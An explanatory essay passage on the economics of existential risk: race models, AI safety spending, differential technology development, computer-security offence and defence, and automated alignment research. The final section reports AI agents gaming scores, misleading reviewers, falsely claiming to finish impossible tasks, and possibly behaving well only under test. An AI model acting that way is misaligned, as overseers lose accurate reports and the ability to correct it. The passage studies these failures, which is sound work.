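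Companies can find themselves in a similar race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. The firms expect to gain from reaching that goal if the market is below a critical size. In a larger market they expect to lose, yet they race anyway. More money always makes the technology arrive sooner, but whether it makes disaster more or less likely depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

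*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes another way the Kuznets curve could fail. If people lock in the values of a powerful AI system before they realise that growth is making extinction more likely, the system may underestimate the risk and never take measures to lower it.

A defender of Trammell and Aschenbrenner could reply that impatience is a bigger obstacle than rivalry. The United States has about a twenty-fifth of the world's people, so valuing foreigners' lives as much as its own citizens' lives would raise its willingness to pay for safety by a factor of about 25. Valuing all future generations equally could raise it far more. But caring about the distant future can also make a race worse, because the winner might control that future.

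Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that if policy is not optimal, the benefit of faster growth may shrink or even reverse. For slower progress to be safer, they say, the failure of policy must be severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. Leaded petrol shows that such a failure can last for most of a century. In their model, growth improves safety largely by bringing strict regulation sooner, and they say explicitly that the paper gives no support to people who, like Andreessen, seem to want hardly any regulation.

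### How much safety is worth buying

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones finds that spending 5 per cent of GDP a year to reduce the danger from AI could be justified if the danger arises within the next two decades. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that price, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year.

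How much is worth spending depends on how well the spending works. A programme that only cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent is worth $10,000 per person, a tenth of the value of eliminating the risk. Jones allows for this in his model and still finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. Stanford GSB (2026) puts that at more than $310 billion a year for the United States, and reports that some of his scenarios justify spending over 20 per cent of GDP. Jones says that he cannot give the exact figure but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

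The same price of a life shows why a company may not spend this money. Suppose a firm with 5,000 employees could earn an extra $100 billion by skipping a safety test, but doing so carried a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The expected loss for its own staff is $50 million, so the firm gains if it counts only them. For all 340 million Americans, the expected loss is about $3.4 trillion, far more than the firm would earn.

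In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) also calculates how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth from AI. The limit is 33 per cent when γ is 1. It drops to 2 per cent or less when γ is 2 or 3, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more possessions and would rather have more years to enjoy what they have. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, the limit would be about 25 per cent even when γ is 3.

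Both high limits show how much the answer depends on preferences. The last limit also treats dying of cancer and dying in an extinction as equally bad for each person, which leaves out everyone who would have been born later. A planner applies one value of γ to everybody, but the people who decide to build a dangerous technology may be far more willing to gamble than the people they expose to it.

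The economist Matt Clancy weighed the benefits of science as a whole against its dangers in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also bring forward inventions such as engineered pathogens. His result depends heavily on whose forecasts of biological disaster he uses. The benefits clearly exceed the risks on the lower forecasts, but the risks can outweigh the benefits on the highest forecasts of extinction for someone who gives great weight to distant generations.

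By Jones's figure, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death is roughly equivalent to losing $1,000 per person. If a year of scientific progress carries that risk, it is worthwhile for people alive now only if it brings each of them more than $1,000 in benefits, including the value of longer life.

### Speeding up only some technologies

Governments and funders can speed up some technologies and slow down others. Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people should try to delay dangerous technologies and hasten protective ones, especially where extinction is at stake. He called this differential technological development.

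If protection in the counterexample with k multiplies danger by (1 + t)^(−m), surviving for ever is possible only when m is greater than k + 1. With k at 1.5 and m at 2, catastrophe is certain. Raising m to 3, with the same initial hazard rate of 10 per cent per period, reduces cumulative risk to 0.2 and gives an 82 per cent chance of surviving for ever. Lowering k to 0.5 while leaving m at 2 has the same effect.

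Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not dispute this. They write that promoting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may reduce the danger of pandemics more than any change in the overall speed of research. Their model does not cover such choices because they study the speed of technology and not its direction, as Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a model of how AI companies should divide their computing power.

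Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in 2022 into a principle for research funders and governments. They described three kinds of technology that reduce risk:

- Safety technologies make a dangerous technology itself less harmful, like the weakened bacteria that early genetic engineers used.
- Defensive technologies protect people from it, like a vaccine against an engineered virus.
- Substitutes do the same job with less danger, as unleaded petrol does.

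All three depend on timing. A vaccine that arrives a year before a virus spreads is worth far more than one that arrives a year after, so a funder can reduce risk by changing the order of two inventions, even if both would have come anyway. Deutsch expresses the same idea when he describes risky laboratory work as a problem of scheduling.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for a version he called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in a November 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism". He shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but thought the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He wanted faster work on defences such as clean indoor air, vaccines, secure software and tools for checking whether information is true. He also thought people who can protect themselves have less need of a powerful state to watch everyone, which was the most troubling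 of Bostrom's remedies.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of clean and dirty technologies, researchers choose the field with the larger market and more earlier work to build on. The same incentives can draw them away from protective technologies, because air filters for a pandemic that may never come have few buyers. Differential development therefore usually needs public money or rules, at least until the protective technology has a market of its own.

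Countries also have to cooperate to delay a dangerous technology, because a rival may continue developing it. Speeding up protection needs less agreement. One country can develop a vaccine without anyone's permission, and others benefit from it.

### Telling protective research from dangerous research

Differential development works only if funders can tell the two kinds of research apart. Sometimes this is easy. A better air filter removes germs from a room and is of little use to anyone who wants to spread them.

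Other research can increase both safety and danger, depending on who uses it. In 2016 a Canadian team led by David Evans rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered by post. The researchers hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics pointed out that the same method could help someone recreate smallpox, a close relative of horsepox that killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century.

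A purely defensive device can also be dangerous. A country that could shoot down most of the nuclear missiles fired back at it might be tempted to strike first, and its rival, fearing this, might strike earlier or build more weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against such missiles.

Basic science is even harder to sort into safe and dangerous, because nobody knows yet what it will lead to. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought invention and development were "hardly separable from underlying scientific inquiry". Von Neumann concluded that prohibiting technology would go against the whole spirit of the industrial age. But Clancy reads him as believing some differential development was feasible, and suggests that even a few years of it could be valuable if AI is about to transform society.

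Gan notes that cloud companies can see whether a computing job is training an AI model or serving customers, but that it is harder to tell safety research from research that makes the model more capable. Even genuine safety research can increase capability. A method that makes a system follow its developers' instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so the company that invents it may earn enough to build a more powerful system sooner.

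A funder can reduce risk even if it sometimes misjudges which projects are dangerous. Suppose half of all proposed projects are protective and half dangerous, and a panel judges 80 per cent of each kind correctly. If it funds only the projects it considers protective, it will fund four protective projects for every dangerous one, instead of one for one. This helps a lot if the danger comes from many small contributions, but much less if a single discovery could be catastrophic, since the panel would still approve a fifth of the dangerous projects.

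## Whether defence keeps pace with attack in computer security

Attackers and defenders of computer systems have competed for decades, and both sides keep inventing new methods. People who expect protective technology to win in other fields therefore often cite computer security as evidence. The argument goes back to 2000, when a well-known programmer warned that some new technologies might end humanity.

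### Joy's warning and Kurzweil's reply

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, warned about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules) in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an article in *Wired*. He argued that these technologies share a danger that earlier weapons lacked, because their products, such as engineered germs, may be able to copy themselves. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large facilities, whereas Joy expected that knowledge alone would let a small group cause a disaster with the new technologies.

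Bill Joy considered defensive technology and rejected it. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, with tiny machines that would destroy dangerous ones. Joy objected that it might attack living things by mistake. He thought that shields against robots and engineered germs would come too late, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threat. He therefore proposed "relinquishment", or giving up research into the most dangerous technologies. His best precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by an international ban in 1972. But the Soviet Union signed the ban and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years.

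The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000). He shared the concern, and expected that an ordinary laboratory would soon be able to make a germ more destructive than an atomic bomb. But he thought that giving up whole fields would deprive patients of treatments and leave the dangerous knowledge to terrorists. He took "a small measure of comfort" from computer viruses, which also copy themselves. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), a discussion printed in the journal *Partisan Review*, he added that defences had "kept pace with the dangers". His argument has five steps:

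1. When computer viruses first appeared, people feared that more sophisticated ones would destroy computer networks.
2. Viruses did become more sophisticated, but defences improved too, and the damage stayed well below a thousandth of the benefit people get from computers.
3. Society managed this with a fairly relaxed effort, because computer viruses rarely kill anyone.
4. It will make a far greater effort against self-copying threats that can kill.
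5. It will therefore probably do even better against them.

The conclusion depends on the unstated premise that more effort would produce enough protection in time. But in addition to defence, Kurzweil wanted regulation, more police surveillance and narrow bans, such as one on machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

Joy agreed with him about computers. He wrote that a program copying itself out of control would at worst disable a machine or a network.

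### Worms, ransomware and NotPetya

Kurzweil had good evidence for his view at the time. In the late 1990s, Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues reported in *Fighting Computer Viruses* that there were more than 10,000 viruses, with about six new ones a day, but that only about 5 per cent had ever turned up on the several hundred thousand computers they monitored for IBM's customers. They were also building an "immune system" for computers. When a computer detected a suspicious program, it would send the program to a central machine, which got the virus to infect decoy programs and worked out how to recognise and remove it. This usually took less than five minutes, after which the machine sent out the cure.

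Kephart and colleagues at IBM were more cautious than Kurzweil. They expected viruses to spread much faster once people no longer had to pass them on by hand, and thought computers would always live with them in "an uneasy coexistence". Their data also suggest that defenders had been lucky. Viruses that infect program files almost died out after 1992, which the team attributed to the popularity of Windows 3.1. These viruses made Windows crash, so users got rid of them, often without knowing that a virus was to blame.

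The next few years were much worse. In July 2001 the Code Red worm, a program that spreads across a network without anyone opening a file, infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. In January 2003 the Slammer worm at first doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds and reached most of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. It disrupted cash machines, airline flights and an emergency telephone service. A five-minute cure would have been too slow, because at Slammer's initial speed the number of infected machines could double about 35 times in five minutes.

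But Microsoft had already published patches, or software corrections, that protected against both worms. It released one a month before Code Red and the other six months before Slammer. The worms still spread because many owners had not installed the patches.

Microsoft then stopped most work on new Windows features for about two months in early 2002 while its programmers looked for security flaws. In 2003 it began publishing patches on a fixed day each month, and in 2004 it turned on by default a firewall that blocks many unwanted connections. Worms on this scale became rarer, which supports Kurzweil's claim that defences improve in response to attacks.

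Attackers changed too, and many of them turned to ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment to restore them. In May 2017 WannaCry, a ransomware worm, spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts in England. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, stopped most of the spread by registering a web address he had found in the code, without knowing that this would switch the worm off.

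NotPetya followed in June 2017. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. Attackers hid it in an update to an accounting program widely used in Ukraine, so companies were infected when they installed the update, as security experts recommend. It then spread through their networks partly by stealing passwords from one machine and using them on others, including machines with the latest Windows patches. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion.

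NotPetya wiped nearly all the machines that stored user accounts and permissions at the shipping company Maersk. One survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it off the network. Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and was running again within about ten days. The recovery was impressive, but depended on luck as well as skill.

### What "kept pace" would mean

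Computer networks survived, and people use them far more than in 2000. If keeping pace means that attacks have not made computers useless, Kurzweil was right.

His claim about costs is harder to defend. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, a third more than in 2023, though most of this was fraud that needed no virus. An attack on the car maker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 stopped production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion. But Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that ransom payments fell from about $1.25 billion in 2023 to $814 million in 2024.

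These losses are still small compared with the benefits of computers. But Kurzweil counted only damage, not the cost of defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a forecast that organisations would spend $213 billion on computer security in 2025. For that to be less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers, the benefit would have to exceed $213 trillion a year, nearly twice the output of the world economy. In the late 1990s, according to the IBM researchers, users spent several hundred million dollars a year on antivirus products. The two figures cover different things, but defenders have clearly had to spend much more to keep up.

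Hospitals offer a partial test of Kurzweil's prediction that lethal threats would bring a much stronger response. Before WannaCry, officials had twice told English health trusts to install the patch that would have protected them, but some still hadn't done so, even though patients' lives depended on their computers. In June 2024 ransomware stopped a laboratory company from processing blood tests for several London hospitals. One of the hospitals later confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly and that a long wait for a test result, caused by the attack, had contributed. Neither Joy nor Kurzweil had expected computer viruses to do much harm of this kind.

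A threat to millions of lives would no doubt get more attention than a threat to one hospital, but the danger still has to be obvious to the people who can act on it. A hospital manager may see only another software update that could interrupt the clinic.

### Brown and Duguid on what technology forecasts leave out

John Seely Brown, chief scientist at Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid answered Joy within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they argued that both enthusiasts and pessimists look at technology with "tunnel vision" and leave out the society around it. In the 1950s, people expected a nuclear power plant in every home, but protests, regulations and accidents slowed nuclear power enormously. Nobody could have predicted this from reactor designs. Governments, courts, professional networks and markets "shape, moderate and redirect"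 what technology does. They gave the year 2000 problem as an example of a danger that people prevented by planning and acting together.

A longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), applied the argument to things that copy themselves. A virus can copy itself only in a suitable environment, and people can change that environment. They have reduced disease by washing their hands, tracing infections and discouraging spitting in public, and a computer user can disconnect from the network. The connections that spread a virus also help people find its source and share a cure.

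This explains the record better than Kurzweil's comparison with an immune system, because a body produces antibodies automatically, while people have to decide to fund computer defences. Managers had to schedule Microsoft's monthly patches, and customers had to install them. Hutchins could stop WannaCry because researchers routinely studied and discussed new attacks.

But social institutions also helped to create these attacks. The US National Security Agency had found the Windows flaw behind WannaCry and kept it secret to use it for spying. Someone stole and published the agency's attack program. The American and British governments blamed NotPetya on the Russian military. Brown and Duguid were right that people can redirect a technology, but some of the best-organised people use it to attack.

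Brown and Duguid also worried that exaggerated warnings do harm. They blamed Thomas Malthus's prediction that population would outgrow the food supply for helping to justify Britain's cruel Poor Laws. That is a reasonable warning about what frightened governments may do, but they based part of their reassurance on a forecast about technology. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's command of language and common sense, and reported that experts at a robotics conference had rated the possibility of robots displacing humans at zero on a scale of zero to five. AI systems now hold fluent conversations and write much of the world's new software, so this part of the argument is far weaker than it was in 2001.

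### When more effort helps the defender

Greater effort may not give better protection, as Kurzweil assumed it would, because attackers can also try harder. The result then depends on the kind of conflict. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied how the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending, changes when both sides invest more.

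For example, a wall that covers half of a border is less than half as good as a complete one, because an attacker can walk round it. The defender gets most of the benefit from building the last sections.

Software has gaps of a similar kind. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the people responsible for the software do not. In the basic model, a program has N flaws. The attacker makes an effort A and the defender an effort D, measured so that one unit finds one flaw on average. If neither effort exceeds N, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is

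A × (N − D) / N.

Suppose a program has N flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the defender will on average have missed a fraction (N − D)/N of the attacker's flaws. If both sides find the same share, s, of 100 flaws, the attacker will on average have 100 × s × (1 − s) flaws that the defender missed.

Suppose a hypothetical program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds a tenth of them. The attacker finds 10, and the defender has probably found one of those, so 9 are known only to the attacker. That number rises to 25 if each side finds half the flaws, then falls back to 9 if each finds nine tenths. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later, because the two sides mostly find different flaws until the defender has searched enough to find most of what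 the attacker has.

The defender has to search very thoroughly to get the full benefit, because an attacker may need only one flaw. The expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses falls below one only when each side finds about 99 of the 100.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic model also assumes that finding a flaw is enough to remove it. In practice, someone has to write a patch, and then every user has to install it. The table shows how much this matters for the same invented program. In the middle column, defenders patch only half of the flaws they find, which gives 100 × s × (1 − s/2). The last column is for a user who installs no patches, when defenders publish a patch for every flaw they find and attackers study each patch to learn what it fixes.

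| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if every flaw the defender finds is patched | Usable flaws if half are patched | Usable flaws against a user who installs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 | 99 |

If defenders patch only half the flaws they discover, exposure keeps rising until they have found every flaw. They must patch more than half for exposure to start falling before then. A user who installs no patches becomes worse off as defenders get better at searching, because attackers learn from each published patch about another flaw that still works against him.

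Two other assumptions could change the result. The basic model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, but real programs constantly gain new code, and new flaws with it. It also assumes that the two sides search independently. If automated tools lead both to the same flaws, the defender benefits, because a flaw is useless to an attacker once the defender has found and fixed it. In the extreme case, both find the same 50 flaws and the defender patches them all, leaving the attacker with none instead of 25.

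More effort on both sides does not always favour the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a ship that fires missiles to stop incoming missiles. Suppose each defensive missile has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its target, and every attacking missile that gets through hits the ship. If each side fires 10 missiles, about two hit the ship, and if each fires 100, about 20 do. The defender cannot fill the air with enough missiles to stop every attack, so extra effort may never start to favour defence.

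### Companies that patch late

Murphy and Stone argue that this reasoning applies to only a small group of companies. Google, for example, can pay experts to look for flaws, and in 2024 it used AI to find one in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the faulty version was released. Most companies depend on old software and have few security staff. A British government survey found that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

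This neglect may have made financial sense. Skilled attackers are scarce, many can earn a good living legally, and some fear prison, so they have attacked far fewer companies than they could have. Companies also rarely have to pay for all the harm an attack causes, such as the trouble to customers whose card numbers are stolen.

AI could change this calculation without making any attack more sophisticated. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that breaking into a small company takes $10,000 worth of skilled labour and has a 5 per cent chance of earning an $80,000 ransom. The expected income is $4,000, so a rational criminal leaves the company alone. If AI reduces the cost to $1,000, the same attack has an expected profit of $3,000. The company's defences are no worse than before, but it had been safe only because attacking it was unprofitable.

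Murphy and Stone expect such companies to invest more in security, but probably only after attackers have done them substantial damage. Companies tend to raise their spending sharply after a successful attack. This is the kind of trial and error Wildavsky defended. It can work if attacks come one at a time, but it works less well if AI lets criminals attack thousands of companies in the same month, before any of them can learn from the others.

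### What AI changed in 2025 and 2026

AI has made flaws much easier to find, and defenders have been among the first to benefit. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge for systems that find and repair flaws automatically. In the final, in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11. Both patching rates are above the one half that matters in the invented example. But a contest can measure only whether a system writes a working patch, and someone still has to accept and install it.

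In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release generally. It gave early access to roughly fifty organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix their programs before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years.

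The formula shows why such a head start is valuable. If defenders can find nine tenths of the flaws in the invented program and patch them all, while attackers can find half, attackers are left with 5 usable flaws, compared with 45 if the rates are swapped.

The benefit depends on developers patching the flaws, and at the time of the announcement, Anthropic said that they had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of those the model had found. That figure exaggerates the problem, because most of the reports were new and developers need time to check and fix each flaw. But it does show that the shortage is now of people to do that work. Volunteers maintain much of the free software that companies rely on, and people using AI can send them reports faster than they can read them. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data for billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for reported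 flaws in early 2026 after receiving too many worthless reports written with AI.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. The simulated network had no staff defending it, so the test does not show whether the model could defeat a well-protected company. It is more informative about the companies that Murphy and Stone describe, which may have nobody watching their networks either. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the institute reported that the newest systems were improving faster than its earlier trend had implied.

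OpenAI restricted its own model in a different way. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of danger in its rules for cybersecurity. The public version refuses advanced requests of this kind, and OpenAI limited the full abilities to a small group of testers, with plans to widen access for defenders. (Attacks that AI agents carry out without anyone asking them to are a separate problem, which such limits on users do not solve.)

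These restrictions allow time for patching, but only while the developer controls every copy of the model and competitors have nothing as capable. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that publishing a program's code, and the flaws in it, has often helped defenders more than attackers. However, it reports that the researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing powerful AI models will probably favour attackers. It adds that a defensive solution helps less when it is difficult or expensive to spread.

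AI may eventually make installing patches easier. A system that can write a patch can also test whether the patch breaks anything, and fear of breaking something is one of the main reasons companies delay. AI could also help them replace old software. But a hospital scanner or factory controller may need its manufacturer's approval for any change, and some manufacturers no longer exist.

### People cannot be patched

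The comparison with computers is weakest for engineered germs, which Kurzweil wanted to draw conclusions about. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the patch to a billion machines overnight. If an attack succeeds, the owner can wipe the computer and restore the files from a backup. Nobody can remove the weak points in the human body that viruses use, or revive a dead patient.

A vaccine is the nearest biological equivalent of a software patch. It has to be safe for people who differ in age and health, so researchers must test it on thousands of volunteers. Factories then have to make billions of doses, and health workers have to give them to people one at a time.

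The COVID-19 pandemic partly confirmed Kurzweil's prediction of an intense response to a lethal threat. New vaccines had usually taken years, but Britain authorised a fully tested one less than eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Vaccines saved many millions of lives, but the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic still caused about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. A virus that spread as easily and killed far more of the people it infected could have done much worse damage before a vaccine was authorised.

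Garfinkel and Dafoe left biological attacks to future work, but the conditions in their model suggest why more effort may not favour the defender in such attacks. In software, a defender who finds a flaw can usually remove it, and a program contains a limited number of flaws. A scientist who learns that a dangerous germ is possible has not protected anyone from it, and nobody can prepare a vaccine for every germ that someone might make. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) similarly argues that even a very capable AI system for predicting protein shapes may not easily find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a weaker system.

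Defenders have some advantages against biological attacks that they lack in computer security. An attacker can test a program thousands of times on a laptop, but making a germ requires a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and the attacker can't easily test whether it spreads between people. Governments can also require companies that sell DNA to check their orders for dangerous sequences, but they have no similar control over someone who writes malicious software at home.

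Defenders can also follow Brown and Duguid by changing the environment in which germs spread. Filters and better ventilation remove airborne germs from a room whatever their genes, so they work against a new virus before anyone has identified it. Supporters of defensive acceleration favour them partly for this reason. These measures come closer than vaccines to protecting against every germ, but they do nothing about germs that spread by touch or in food, and owners would have to install them in millions of buildings before an outbreak began.

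## Whether AI can make AI safe in time

People had to invent, build and install every remedy described so far, from the household fuse to the air filter. AI may be the first dangerous technology that can do much of the research on its own remedy. If so, protection might improve as fast as the danger grows.

The main danger here is that people lose control of a very capable AI system. The remedy is alignment, which means making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. A poorly aligned chatbot may flatter its users, but a poorly aligned system that can run businesses and break into computers could do far more harm and could resist correction.

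### A plan in which each system helps align the next

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe and then criticise a plan for automating alignment research. Researchers first build AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and confirm that the agents are not secretly pursuing other goals. The agents then help align a slightly more capable successor and collect evidence that it is safe. The successor does the same for the next system, and people hand over more of the research each time.

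The plan rests on three premises:

1. AI can do the research.
2. People can check the results.
3. Safety research speeds up at least as much as the research that makes AI more capable.

It matters how much AI speeds up safety research relative to the research that builds dangerous systems. Suppose that, at today's pace, a company needs 24 months of research to build a dangerous system and 24 months of research to make it safe. If AI makes both kinds of research four times as fast, both finish in six months. If AI makes the first kind four times as fast but safety research only twice as fast, the company will have done half of the safety work when the dangerous system is ready.

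Work that AI cannot speed up also limits how much AI can shorten safety research. If people spend six of the 24 months weighing evidence, the research takes at least six months however fast the agents are, and ten and a half months if agents do the rest four times as fast as people. Brooks made the same argument about programming tools.

### Agents with a score to improve

The best evidence that AI can do safety research comes from Anthropic. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents built on the company's model Claude Opus 4.8 were given ten known faults to correct in smaller AI models. The faults included deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Public tests already existed for all ten.

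Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it to the small model for about half an hour and received a score. It could also see what the other agents had tried.

The score measured how far the method closed the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean (for three tests, the cube root of their product), so an agent could not do well by improving one test and neglecting the others. A method that closes 60 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on the third scores zero, although its ordinary average is 40 per cent.

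For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke the faults, these methods reduced nearly all of them.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience each had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's own summary, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception and the human researchers closed 20 per cent. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

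The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues point out. The human researchers had one attempt and could not improve it after seeing a score. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which would make them look better even if they were only as capable as the researchers.

Another of their experiments, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, comes closer to the plan. The corrected model scored 65 per cent on alignment, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, and the early version had already had some alignment training. The score also covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to correct.

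An automatic monitor and a second review found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these cases an agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden method. Chen and colleagues reported no methods that came from cheating, but they note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

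### Agents that had to use their own judgement

Much research has no score for an AI to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of computing credit to answer each question, plus money for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded its work.

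They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had started with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and concluded that no method of that kind would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded this paper, called the reasoning "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents left more than half of their credit unspent, and both papers were over the conference's page limit.

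The agents did much better at the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. Of the eleven colleagues who had made predictions, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But a repeat of one project with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures.

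The agents in both studies used the same model, so the difference in their success probably came mostly from the tasks. An agent can find a good method by trying 150 of them if it can test which is best, but it does much worse when it has to decide what would count as an answer. Models released since then are more capable and may have better judgement. For now, AI seems able to do a substantial part of safety research, but not to work out which dangers to test for.

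### Mistakes that reviewers miss

People must also be able to tell whether the agents' work is right. Bowkis and colleagues separate crisp tasks, such as mathematical proofs, where experts can agree on the answer, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Deciding whether a model that behaved well in a laboratory will also do so when it controls something important is a fuzzy task, and people may judge it badly without finding out.

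Combining the results of several tests is hard for a similar reason. Suppose a company runs five tests, each of which would miss a dangerous system one time in ten. If the tests fail independently, all five miss it one time in 100,000. But if there is a 2 per cent chance that the system recognises tests and behaves well only during them, all five miss it at least 2 per cent of the time, or 2,000 times as often. The DC-10's three hydraulic systems could also fail together, but engineers could see how one explosion might disable all three.

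Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch, partly because developers train AI on human approval. This training removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the system that it is being tested.

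There is already evidence that AI systems misreport their work. According to figures collected by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29 per cent of samples. Testers could catch this easily because they knew the tasks were impossible, but in real research nobody knows in advance whether a task can be done.

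In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Wildavsky recommended this kind of trial and error, but it fails if people discover a mistake only after losing control of a system they thought was safe. Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate how often serious errors would get through, so their argument gives reason to doubt the plan but does not prove that it will fail.

AI might also help with checking. In experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI reviewer repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts and raised many of the objections that human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

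Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and the monitor that caught cheating by Anthropic's agents read this text. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, which weakens one of the few ways to notice a bad intention before a system acts on it.

Tests also take time to build. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network for agents to attack. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in just over five hours, and the institute reported that the test "was solved the first time we used it". As in the institute's earlier simulation, nobody was defending the network, but it now needs a harder test.

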